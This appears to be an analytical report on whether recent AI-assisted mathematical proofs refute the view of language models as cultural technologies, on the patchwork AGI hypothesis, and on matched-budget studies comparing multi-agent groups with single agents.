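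An internal OpenAI system independently reached a similar result, which the company announced on October 26 along with its Lean files (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). Many proofs that other problems are hard assumed the hypothesis, so the refutation removes their support. It won't speed anything up, because OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store, as Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*.

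The two companies overlapped again in November, when Anthropic and, a few hours later, OpenAI published computer-checked proofs that two classes of problems called VP and VNP are different, as Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. The proofs show that the work of computing the permanent of a table of numbers must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size. The permanent is a sum of products like the determinant, but without the minus signs. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who called this the year's most important result in computational complexity, at least for now. The more famous question of P versus NP remains open.

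On December 2, Anthropic released a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem. If you rotate a ball, the line through its poles stays where it is. The problem was whether every reasonably well-behaved linear transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space (a separable Hilbert space) likewise keeps some smaller part of the space within itself, and the counterexample shows that the answer is no. Anthropic credits the work to an internal Claude model and says its researchers read it, confirmed it and again improved the presentation.

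People did more in the other two cases. Alpöge chose the Riemann hypothesis, which had attracted him since his student days. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he began the search in a simpler setting, then steered it towards another in which he hoped to combine two ideas, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. It would be hard to divide the credit between them, and reading the proof doesn't yet help. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, 2026).

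Of the results here, Google DeepMind's proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, also from December 2, bears most directly on populations of agents. An ordinary whole number splits into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems. If the square root of −5 is allowed, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). A class group measures this failure, and the conjecture predicts how often each kind of class group occurs. *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that a team of agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4 did the work under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and that a computer checked the main theorems. A team of agents can therefore produce new mathematics. But nobody can tell whether the proof required a team without running a single copy of Gemini 4 on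 the same problem, and the results from Anthropic suggest that one model can make substantial progress alone.

### Old answers and wrong statements

Some results that companies have announced as discoveries were already known. Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and the mathematician Terence Tao has been tracking AI solutions to them. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that 14 of 32 such solutions had already appeared in earlier papers. In 2025 OpenAI claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the mathematician who maintains the list of these problems called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because the answers were already in print.

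This is what we would expect if models work like a library catalogue. A forgotten paper can be hard to find, especially if it uses different vocabulary from the question, and a system that connects the two is useful even if it discovers nothing. Sometimes a problem is called open only because nobody has found the published solution. But 18 of the 32 solutions were not in any earlier paper that Tao's tracking turned up. Retrieval also doesn't explain the larger results well. Complexity theorists had built on the Exponential Time Hypothesis for years, so somebody would surely have noticed a published refutation.

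Lean can check that each step of a proof follows, but it can't check whether the theorem proved is the one people care about. According to Novaknown, about 38 of 290 computer-checked files that OpenAI released in October did not state the theorem claimed in the accompanying paper. The company also withdrew three of its 722 AI-written papers within a day because of a sign error.

The statement therefore needs a separate check, and the main results have had one. For the Riemann hypothesis, separately written tools compared the conclusion with a statement that mathematicians had already vetted in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and an independent rebuild reproduced the exported proof byte for byte. Szeider examined OpenAI's Lean statement about 3-SAT and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, although with a somewhat weaker bound than the paper's. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit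 of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an independent rebuild that passed three checking programs. The audit also confirmed that the theorem concerns Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians already had counterexamples for the broader class of Banach spaces, so a proof about those would not have been new.

### What a defender can still say

Defenders of the cultural technology view can point out that mathematics is unusual in having checkers that reject every false step. Yiu and colleagues object to calling a model's false statements "hallucinations" because the word implies that the model otherwise tells truth from falsehood, which they say it doesn't. In computer-checked mathematics, Lean makes that distinction. No such program exists for a marriage proposal or a housing policy, and Williams raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems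 in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

The reply is a good warning against extrapolating from mathematics to everything else, but it doesn't show that no discovery took place. A chemist also depends on instruments to find out which ideas are wrong, and the chemist still gets credit for the discovery. Like those instruments, a checker doesn't propose ideas. There are so many possible proofs of any length that a program trying them at random would never reach an interesting one, so most of the achievement lies in proposing steps that are likely to work.

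Defenders can also point out that people set the problems. Riemann stated his conjecture in 1859, and the other problems above were also already famous, so people had already recognized that they were worth solving. This matters for Farrell and colleagues' definition of an intelligent agent, which includes forming new goals, but it matters less for whether models only pass on knowledge, because a doctoral student who solves a problem that a supervisor assigned has still discovered something.

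Then there is recombination. Perhaps the models put together ideas that were all in the literature already, which Farrell and colleagues always said they could do. The evidence for this is fairly good. Anthropic's 3-SAT paper has 92 references, which range from standard complexity theory to a survey of the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system, and few people know both subjects well. Two companies also reached the same results within days of each other, twice. When this happens among human scientists, historians usually take it as a sign that the necessary pieces were lying around. (It might just mean that the companies train similar models and point them at the same targets.)

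But being restricted to recombination is less of a limit if recombination can do a lot. In a March interview that Williams quotes, Tao said that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof should need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. Nobody can yet say which of these Alpöge and Claude found. If it was a connection, then recombination was enough to solve the most famous open problem in mathematics, and we can no longer predict what models will be unable to do from the claim that they "only recombine". Experiments with models trained only on old text could separate the two kinds of novelty better than arguments about individual proofs.

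### Which premises the results refute

The argument about scaling starts from a view of institutions and a definition of an intelligent agent, and no theorem can support or undermine either. The results do count against the premise that a large model is a statistical summary of things people have made and lacks an intelligent agent's capacities. If this means that models can only return what somebody already knew, it is now false, and the algorithm for 3-SAT is enough to show this, whatever one thinks of the Riemann proof.

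The agents in the 2025 blicket experiment worked out one kind of rule from what they observed but missed the other, so they could only partly learn from new evidence. Whether models can form new goals remains untested. A model that splits a proof into steps sets itself subgoals, but no one reported in any of these cases that a model had decided, unasked, that a question was interesting. Yiu and colleagues describe children as curious and intrinsically motivated, as a child might show by continuing to play with the blicket detector after the experiment ends.

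Whether models can learn from the physical world is just as open a question. All the proofs came from work with symbols, and the experiments in *TasteVal* ran on computers, where a failed trial wastes little time or money and measurements are exact. In a laboratory or a kitchen, failed trials waste more and measurements are less exact. Farrell's claim that large models are badly placed to learn from physical reality could be entirely right, but Farrell would now have to give up mathematics as an example or explain why a proof checker doesn't count as contact with something outside the text.

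The premise about scale itself remains largely untested because nobody has isolated the effect of scale. Yiu and colleagues questioned scaling in 2023 by asking whether building the tallest tower was the best way to reach the moon. Developers have since scaled models up further, but they have also added a great deal of reinforcement learning and let models compute for much longer before answering. The models that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis combined all of these. Their success therefore can't show that more text and computing power would have been enough on their own, and it gives Farrell and colleagues no reason to withdraw the narrow claim that they wouldn't be.

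## How could many limited agents add up to a general intelligence?

Several of the proofs from the autumn of 2026 came from a single model working with some people. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind think general intelligence could arrive without any one model being that strong. Their example is a financial analysis that no single agent can produce. Agent A, the orchestrator, splits up the job. Agent B searches for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D runs code to work out the trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary.

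The patchwork AGI hypothesis extends this from one task to nearly all of them. A large enough network of agents might be able to do anything people routinely do, even if every agent in it falls far short. The agents' skills would have to be uneven in useful ways, and most jobs would have to be divisible into parts that some agent can do. There would also have to be a reason to keep many specialists instead of one generalist, and the agents would need a way to find and hire one another.

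### What a patchwork needs

AI skills are uneven. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the same model may reason at PhD level on a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. The software around a model, called scaffolding, adds to this unevenness. Scaffolding that takes an agent through a legal review step by step makes it better at legal reviews but sometimes worse at other work.

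Uneven skills help only if different agents have different gaps. If every task goes to the agent that does it best, a population can do any task that at least one member can do, plus any job that splits into such tasks. But if all the members are bad at the same task, sending it to a different agent doesn't help. This is a concern because many agents run on the same few models. Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in agents being copies of one model, since copies are less likely to work against each other. But copies also share the model's weaknesses, even if they have different tools and instructions.

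The financial example makes the problem look easier than it is. Agents A to D mostly lacked access rather than ability. A developer can let one agent search, read documents and run code, and that agent could write the report alone. Access does matter in practice, since a bank won't let just any agent read its clients' records, and the paper deliberately includes access in its phrase "skills and affordances", where an affordance is something an agent's situation allows it to do. But if a developer gives four agents one permission each and they succeed together, we haven't learned much about where intelligence comes from.

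When no single agent can do a job, the agents can split it further, reframe it or work on it together. This gets around some limits, such as the amount of text a model can take in at once (its context window). Ten agents can read ten long filings that together wouldn't fit into one agent's window. Splitting a job works less well when the pieces depend on one another, as when ten agents each write a chapter of a detective novel and have to agree on who committed the crime.

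Tomašev and colleagues expect many specialist agents because the strongest models cost too much for the vast majority of tasks, so businesses often choose something cheaper that is good enough. Even if the strongest models became much cheaper, a custom specialist might still cost slightly less. They therefore expect a lot of progress to come from better routers, which are programs that send each task to a suitable agent. This is a plausible forecast of what companies will buy, but it doesn't show whether a group of specialists will reach general intelligence before a single model does. Companies can only reject a do-everything model as too expensive once somebody has built one, and that model would be an AGI even if few people could afford it.

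Finally, the agents need common standards for describing what they can do and asking for work. Tomašev and colleagues name the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which connects agents to one another. They think the spread of such standards may matter as much as the agents' own skills. It may also be slow. When firms adopted electricity and computers, they first had to spend heavily on reorganising, and measured productivity fell before it rose. If agents remain troublesome to hire, the network will stay sparse. If hiring one becomes almost effortless, the network could grow very quickly. (A standard format for requests doesn't, however, tell an agent whether the one it is about to hire is any good.)

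### Tasks of 27 hours

The paper's premise that most models have time horizons of under three hours is now out of date. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If one agent can do ever longer jobs, a single system might become an AGI before any patchwork does.

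To measure a horizon, METR's researchers record how long skilled people take on each task and let the model try the same tasks. They then fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of just under seven hours.

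The trend is more certain than the number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. These uncertainties don't support the three-hour figure, since even 27 hours divided by 2.3 is almost 12.

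The broader premise, that skills are patchy, has held up much better. METR also gave models work that takes judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models designed new tests for AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real work from Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

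These results count against a single AGI arriving very soon, but they also give little support to the patchwork hypothesis. If all the leading models have poor judgment about research, a population of them has no member with good judgment for the others to delegate to. The hypothesis requires agents to fill the gaps in each other's abilities, and the gaps that remain may be ones that nearly all agents share.

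Perhaps a population could still manage longer jobs than its members can by splitting them into short pieces. On the curve above, whether this helps depends on the steepness, b. With a four-hour horizon, a 16-hour job and b = 1, an agent that attempts the whole job succeeds with probability 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If the job is split into 16 one-hour pieces, an agent succeeds at each with probability 1/(1 + 1/4), or 80%, but the chance that all 16 come out right is 0.8^16, or about 3%. Splitting therefore makes success less likely here, though with a steeper curve, at b = 2, it raises the chance from about 6% to 38%.

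Checking makes a much bigger difference. Suppose that b is 1 again, but a program can tell whether each piece is right, and agents get three attempts at each. The chance of success on a piece rises to 99.2%, and the chance for the whole job to about 88%. This calculation is generous because it treats failures as independent and assumes that nothing gets lost when agents pass work along. But it suggests that a population will do best on work that is easy to check, such as programming and formal mathematics. A single agent can also check and retry its own pieces on this kind of work. The judgment tasks on which models are weakest are also the hardest to check.

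### Is the orchestrator the general intelligence?

Tomašev and colleagues describe several ways a network of agents could become an AGI. It could happen gradually, as agents with new skills join. It could also happen suddenly, if a person, or perhaps an automated process, introduces an orchestrator that is better at splitting tasks and choosing agents and tools for them. They also think it "not inconceivable" that the network could do without a central orchestrator, if agents can look one another up in directories and borrow or buy the skills they lack.

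The problem is that the orchestrator has to do so much. In the financial example, Agent A has to determine what belongs in a financial analysis and what to find out first. It should detect if Agent C has mistaken thousands for millions, and it has to decide when the report is good enough. An orchestrator that could do this for every task people routinely do would need a working understanding of nearly everything. It would then be natural to call the orchestrator the general intelligence and the specialists its tools.

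A sudden transition makes this objection stronger. If all the specialists were already connected, and the network could do anything a day after a new orchestrator joined, the orchestrator would be the only thing that had changed.

Drexler (2019) gives a good reply in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on which Tomašev and colleagues draw. He observes that managing a chemical-processing business takes knowledge that overlaps only a little with organic chemistry. A network of agents could therefore pass the test of breadth even if the orchestrator managing it is very bad at chemistry, law and accounting, and would itself fail the test badly.

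Drexler also shows how a program could match tasks to specialists without understanding either. Neural networks can turn a description of a task into a long list of numbers, or vector, so that similar descriptions get similar vectors. If q is the vector for a task and k the vector for a service that some AI system offers, their similarity is

(q · k) / (|q| |k|),

the cosine of the angle between them. It is close to 1 for a good match and close to 0 for an unrelated pair. The program works this out for every service and picks the highest. Online shops match searches to products in much the same way, across billions of products. Drexler pictures services as tiles that cover a space of possible tasks, where a gap between the tiles is a service that nobody has built yet.

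This handles the matching, but somebody still has to divide the job into pieces that correspond to tiles and judge the results. The manager of the chemical business may know no chemistry, but she can ask a chemist to explain a delay and tell when the explanation doesn't make sense. Drexler's reply shows that an orchestrator need not be able to do every specialist's job. But human managers are generally intelligent, so their example can't show that a narrow orchestrator would be enough.

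A patchwork with a strong central orchestrator is therefore hard to distinguish from one capable planner with a lot of help. The version without an orchestrator avoids the objection and is more original, but it is also the one Tomašev and colleagues propose most cautiously.

### Drexler's services and Bostrom's collectives

Drexler called his own version Comprehensive AI Services. He argued that advances in AI let people automate more and more human tasks, including the tasks that make up AI research. People would therefore be able to automate AI research piece by piece, and AI would improve faster and faster without any single system that rewrites itself. The result would be a growing collection of services, such as translation or engineering design, including the service of developing new services. In a talk published by Effective Altruism (2018), Drexler explained that he uses "comprehensive"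 in place of the "general" in AGI because people take "AGI" to mean an agent, while he sees agents as just one kind of product.

The biggest difference between Drexler's network and the patchwork is that his includes a service for developing new services. Tomašev and colleagues mostly describe how tasks reach existing agents. But people's jobs change all the time, and a network that could do everything people routinely did last year might not be able to do everything they do this year. Drexler treats general intelligence as the ability to develop new capabilities, so his network would respond to a new kind of task by building something that can do it. This ability seems closer to what we admire in human intelligence, but it is also much harder to build out of limited parts, because dividing AI research among several systems doesn't solve its hard problems.

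The parts also differ, since Drexler's services can be superhuman at what they do, whereas the agents in a patchwork may be mediocre. Drexler's report is also partly a recommendation. He argues that services that people design for bounded tasks and steer by concrete human goals would deliver what people want from AGI with less risk. He recognised that harmful agent-like behaviour could emerge from such a system without anybody intending it, but Tomašev and colleagues are mainly concerned about a general intelligence that nobody set out to build.

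The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an earlier version in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. This is a far higher bar than AGI, which a patchwork could reach by matching what ordinary people do, without far outperforming all of today's organisations. Bostrom doesn't require the members to be limited, and they could be human beings. He treats firms and scientific communities as more modest collective intelligences. He expected collectives to do best on problems that can be split into parts that members solve in parallel and verify separately, which agrees with the calculation about the 16-hour job.

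### When does a network count as one system?

Some members of a network may be people. In the first version of their paper, Tomašev and colleagues listed legal standing, established relationships of trust and a physical body among the things people might contribute. A network of agents buying a house, for example, might hire a surveyor to look at the roof and a notary to witness the signatures, and neither would need to know what the purchase was for.

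The revised paper concedes that human participation arguably trivialises the idea, so it requires the agents to set the objectives and do the coordinating. But it also describes a mature economy of agents in which the main human role is "orchestration and verification". People would then be doing work that the paper reserves for agents, so the economy would fail the paper's own test and be only a modern economy with excellent software.

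Even a network without people might not be a single AI system. Tomašev and colleagues compare groups of agents to corporations and to financial markets, and a corporation is more like a single system than a market is. A corporation has officers, a budget and usually a plan, and some philosophers argue that it can have beliefs and aims that differ from those of its members. A financial market has no officers, budget or plan of its own. It combines scattered information through prices, as in Hayek's tin example, without pursuing any goal. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to form groups of both kinds, and they call the economic version of AGI a "state of affairs".

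Drexler objects in general to treating a set of agents as one entity. A customer who deals with several agents can choose between competitors, and describing them all as a single agent leaves out that choice. There is also no standard way to combine the preferences of several agents into those of one.

How much this matters depends on the question. If we are asking whether AI can do everything that people routinely do, a market counts as much as a corporation, provided that customers can bring it any ordinary job and get the job done. The economic consequences would also be much the same. But a market is a poor candidate for a system that knows or wants anything. Farrell and Shalizi could accept a general-purpose market of agents without giving up any of their claims about large models, since they already hold that institutions solve problems without having intentions.

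A definition broad enough to include markets could also include things that aren't intelligent, such as a shelf of programs with one for every task. Tomašev and colleagues therefore ask whether the network *routinely* solves tasks that no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range. The shelf fails this test because someone else has to choose the program. An economy in which people do all the choosing would fail for the same reason.

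### The argument from earlier leaps

Evans and colleagues reach a similar expectation by looking at history rather than by asking which agents could cover a list of tasks. They claim that each earlier "intelligence explosion" came from a new social unit, not from an upgrade to individual brains. Primate intelligence, they write, grew with the size of the group rather than the difficulty of the habitat. Language let knowledge build up over generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy then stored social intelligence in institutions that could coordinate over longer periods than any member could.

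They see AI agents as the next step in this sequence. When an agent has divided a task among copies of itself, they imagine, a copy that gets stuck could start a group of its own, which would dissolve once it had solved the problem. People would belong to many such groups, sometimes directing a crowd of agents and sometimes sharing one agent with a crowd of people. Intelligence would then grow "like a city", with no central mind. (They also argue that a single reasoning model already works by something like an internal debate.)

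The argument doesn't require the members to be limited, so stronger models don't weaken it. But some of the examples support it better than others. The finding about primates comes from Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis, the hypothesis that species living in larger groups have a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain. Social life may have driven this change, but it happened in individual brains. Language is hard to classify for a similar reason. Human brains are more than three times the size of a bonobo's, and we can't test what language would have done without the larger brain.

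Writing is the best example. Human brains have hardly changed in the five thousand years since the Sumerian scribe, but people can now do far more together. However, everybody who took part was already a general intelligence. The scribe may not have understood the grain economy, but he could see that the grain was mouldy, suspect a colleague of theft, or give up accounting and learn to make pots. Farrell and colleagues argue that institutions work only because their members can do such things. History therefore gives good reason to think that connecting general intelligences makes them far more capable, but it doesn't show that connecting limited ones produces a general intelligence. If individual AI agents become generally intelligent first, the comparison with writing will fit them well, but the patchwork hypothesis, which expects general intelligence to emerge first from groups of limited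 agents, will have been wrong.

A fairer test would use groups whose members are not intelligent in this way, and biology offers some. Evans and colleagues compare the coming change to the major transitions in evolution, one of which occurred when single cells joined into larger organisms. A brain can learn chemistry even though no single neuron can, so limited parts can form a general intelligence. Ants are a less encouraging case. A colony finds food and builds nests that no single ant could plan, but it has never learned to do much else.

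The difference seems to lie in how the whole gets organised. Evolution selected whole animals, brains included, over hundreds of millions of years, and learning adjusts the connections between neurons throughout an animal's life. Something similar happened on a small scale in a translation system that Drexler describes. One part of the network passed fragments of sentences to a few "experts", which it chose from thousands of small networks. The experts all had the same design, but during training they came to specialise in different aspects of the text without anyone assigning their specialities. This worked because errors in the final translation led to adjustments throughout the system, both in the experts and in the part that chose between them.

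Agents owned and run by different companies have no such common training. Payment is the closest substitute, since an agent that does bad work should lose customers. This may work well when the customer can see which agent did what. But if a financial report passes through five agents and comes out with a wrong figure, the customer may not notice the error, or may not know which agent to stop paying.

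## When does a group of agents outperform one model with the same resources?

Ten agents that each work for an hour use about ten times as much computing as one agent working for an hour. If the group does better, the reason may be how its members work together or just the extra computing, since a single model also tends to do better when it has longer to think. Researchers separate these explanations by giving the single agent and the group the same total resources, which is called a matched budget.

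It isn't obvious which resources to match. Researchers can match the tokens used for reasoning, all the tokens that agents read and write, the number of calls to the model, or the time until the answer arrives. Matching time favours groups, because their members can work in parallel, but counting every token puts them at a disadvantage to single agents, because members have to read one another's messages.

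The patchwork hypothesis holds that general intelligence will first appear in a group of limited agents. Testing it requires comparing the group with one of its members given the same total resources. If that member can do all the group's work, the group has no ability that its members lack. A company might still prefer the group because it finishes sooner, but the group's success wouldn't show that intelligence can come from interaction.

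### Six kinds of work

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a way of organising agents. The strongest of their nine models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now about a year old. The study compared a single agent with four kinds of group. In an independent group, the agents never talk, and a program joins their answers. A centralised group has an orchestrator. In a decentralised group, the agents debate. A hybrid group has an orchestrator and some direct messages between members.

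| Task | Single agent's score | Change with the best kind of group | Change with the worst kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

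The changes are relative, so +80.8% in financial analysis means the score rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. The average change across all six benchmarks and every kind of group was −0.3%, but the results varied widely between tasks.

Kim and colleagues looked at records of what the agents did to find out why. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. In a centralised group, one agent researched the recipe, another checked the inventory and a third did the crafting. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages used tokens that could have gone into reasoning. In financial analysis, a single agent searched one source after another and examined none of them in much depth. A group could have one agent read the news, another read company filings and a third study operations, because none of these jobs depends much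 on the others.

They also report that adding agents tends to lower performance once a single agent gets more than about 45% of a benchmark right. This makes sense, since a good agent leaves fewer mistakes for others to fix, but the 45% figure is very rough. It comes from dividing one coefficient of a statistical model by another, and the numerator is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Some results in the table also don't fit the threshold. Debating groups did slightly better than the single agent on office tasks, where it scored 62.9%, and groups with an orchestrator did much worse than it on command-line tasks, where it scored only 34.4%.

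The statistical model predicts scores only modestly well, accounting for about 37% of the variation across held-out configurations (R² = 0.373). A simpler version that uses only the AI model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches an R² of 0.360, so detailed measurements of coordination add little. The full version is better at ranking ways of organising the agents, and it picks the best one for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice.

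The budgets were only loosely matched. Kim and colleagues gave the single agent more rounds of work to make up for the group's parallel effort, but they put the groups' token use at 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's for the same performance. Some of the gain in financial analysis may therefore come from extra computing. The losses in planning are more convincing, because extra computing should have helped the groups. (The software and command-line results rest on only 20 tasks per configuration, so one task is worth five percentage points.)

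### The argument that one agent should always win

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) give a general reason to expect a single large language model (LLM) agent to outperform a group with the same resources. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, and let C be everything in the single agent's context. In a group, the agent that gives the final answer sees only messages, M, that other agents have written from C. The mutual information I(Y;C) measures how much learning C reduces uncertainty about Y.

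There are two ways to add up what C and M together reveal about Y, depending on which comes first:

I(Y;C) + I(Y;M | C) = I(Y;M) + I(Y;C | M).

The term I(Y;M | C) is what the messages add for someone who already knows C. That is zero, because the agents wrote the messages from C and nothing else. The last term can't be negative, since information never increases uncertainty on average. So

I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M).

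This is the data processing inequality. Suppose a crime has four equally likely suspects, and the full case file identifies the culprit. The file then carries two bits of information about who did it. A summary that only narrows the field to two suspects carries one bit, and even the best detective working from it will name the wrong person half the time.

A single agent with the full file could write the summary itself and then answer from the summary. It would do exactly as well as the group, so its best performance with the file is at least as good as the group's.

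The argument assumes that the single agent uses its whole context perfectly. It also ignores how hard information is to use. A coded letter and its key contain everything in the decoded letter, but the decoded letter is easier to read. Finally, the argument assumes that the messages contain nothing from outside C. If an agent runs a search that the single agent didn't run, its message can contain something new, although a single agent with enough budget could have run the search too.

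Tran and Kiela tested the prediction on multi-hop questions, which require several linked facts, such as the birthplace of the mother of a film's director. They gave single agents and groups the same number of tokens for reasoning. With 1,000 tokens, a single agent answered 41.8% of questions correctly, averaged over four models and two benchmarks, compared with 37.9% for agents working in sequence and 38.8% for debating agents. With 10,000 tokens, the gap between a single agent and debating agents was smaller, at 42.6% to 42.0%. Groups did better with 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela discount this result because 100 tokens left too little room for useful reasoning in either setup.

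Tran and Kiela could have emphasised one exception more. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, their strongest model, debate beat the standard single agent on the harder benchmark at every budget from 500 tokens up. At 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% and the standard single agent scored 41.9%. But a single agent prompted to analyse the question first scored 45.5%, so much of debate's advantage may come from getting the model to think more. Tran and Kiela also warn that they could match Gemini's budgets only approximately.

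Tran and Kiela then damaged the context to see when the single agent would lose its lead. When they replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones, agents working in sequence clearly did better than a single agent. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent stayed ahead. So a group can do better if a single agent struggles to use its context. The researchers damaged the context deliberately, but a working agent may damage its own just by filling it up.

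A group of agents can save time by reducing the number of steps that must happen one after another. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) proves that for transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, this requires more communication between agents as the task grows. For some tasks, no amount of communication reduces the number of steps substantially.

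### A million steps without a mistake

Tang, Liang and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite result in *On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. They classify tasks by depth, the number of steps in a chain of reasoning, and width, the range of abilities each step needs. They prove that a group's relative advantage grows with both, and grows without limit as depth increases.

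For example, an agent that gets each step right with probability 0.9 completes 50 steps with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Now suppose that three agents attempt every step independently, and that a selector picks a correct answer 99% of the time when there is one. The chance of getting a step right rises to 0.99 × (1 − 0.1³), or about 0.989, and the chance of getting all 50 right rises to about 58%. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't account for the group making three times as many attempts, and it assumes that the agents' mistakes are independent.

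Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, got this kind of arrangement to work on a very large scale. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1). In earlier experiments, leading models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but almost never with many more.

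They gave each move to a fresh call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model. The prompt contained the strategy, the previous move and the position of every disk. The program then repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If a call is right with probability p, mistakes are independent and there is only one wrong answer to compete with, the right answer gets k votes ahead first with probability

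1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, voting picks the wrong move about once in a billion moves, so the chance of solving the whole puzzle is about 99.9%. The system made no mistakes, compared with about a thousand expected without voting.

Small steps also limit the compute that voting requires. If each call had to produce m moves, two correct calls would have to agree on all of them, and the expected compute would grow roughly in proportion to p^(−m), where p is the chance of getting a single move right. With one move per call, compute grows only slightly faster than the number of moves in the task.

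This shows how reliable a system of unreliable parts can be, but it doesn't show much intelligence. People had already divided the task into moves, and every prompt contained the solution strategy. Meyerson and colleagues did this deliberately, to study whether models could carry out a plan rather than think of one. They acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle. The calls are also barely agents in this report's sense, since each makes one move and then stops. A single agent could have used the same voting method if a program had cleared its context after every move.

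### The cost of a long memory and the cost of a handoff

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, explain how all these results can be true. An agent that works alone keeps everything it has read and written in its context, and it tends to make more mistakes as that context grows. A group avoids this by giving each member a fresh context, but information may be lost whenever one agent passes a summary to another.

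Their example is an agent that checks a ledger, one transaction at a time. The instructions take up 1,000 tokens and every transaction adds 400. If c is the number of tokens in the context, the failure cost of a step is

g(c) = 0.002 + 0.000005c.

The cost of a step is the negative natural logarithm of the chance of getting it right. This lets the costs of different steps be added, and the chance that all of them succeed is e^(−total cost). Anchan and Sen chose the numbers to be plausible rather than taking them from measurements.

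For a single agent, the context at transaction t is 1,000 + 400t tokens, so the cost of that transaction is 0.007 + 0.002t. Over L transactions, the total is

0.008L + 0.001L².

Because of the squared term, the agent's failure rate rises from about 1% at the first transaction to about 5% at the 22nd and about 19% at the 100th.

Now give every transaction to a new agent, which starts from a 300-token summary. The first agent needs no summary, and its cost is 0.009. Each later agent has a context of 1,000 + 300 + 400 = 1,700 tokens, so its step costs 0.0105, and the handoff loss adds 0.02. The total is

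0.009 + 0.0305(L − 1).

Subtracting this from the single agent's total gives (L − 1)(0.001L − 0.0215). This is positive when L is greater than 21.5, so splitting is better with 22 or more transactions.

| Transactions | One agent | A new agent for every transaction | A new agent for every five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 22 | 51.7% | 52.2% | 68% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 4.8% | 16% |

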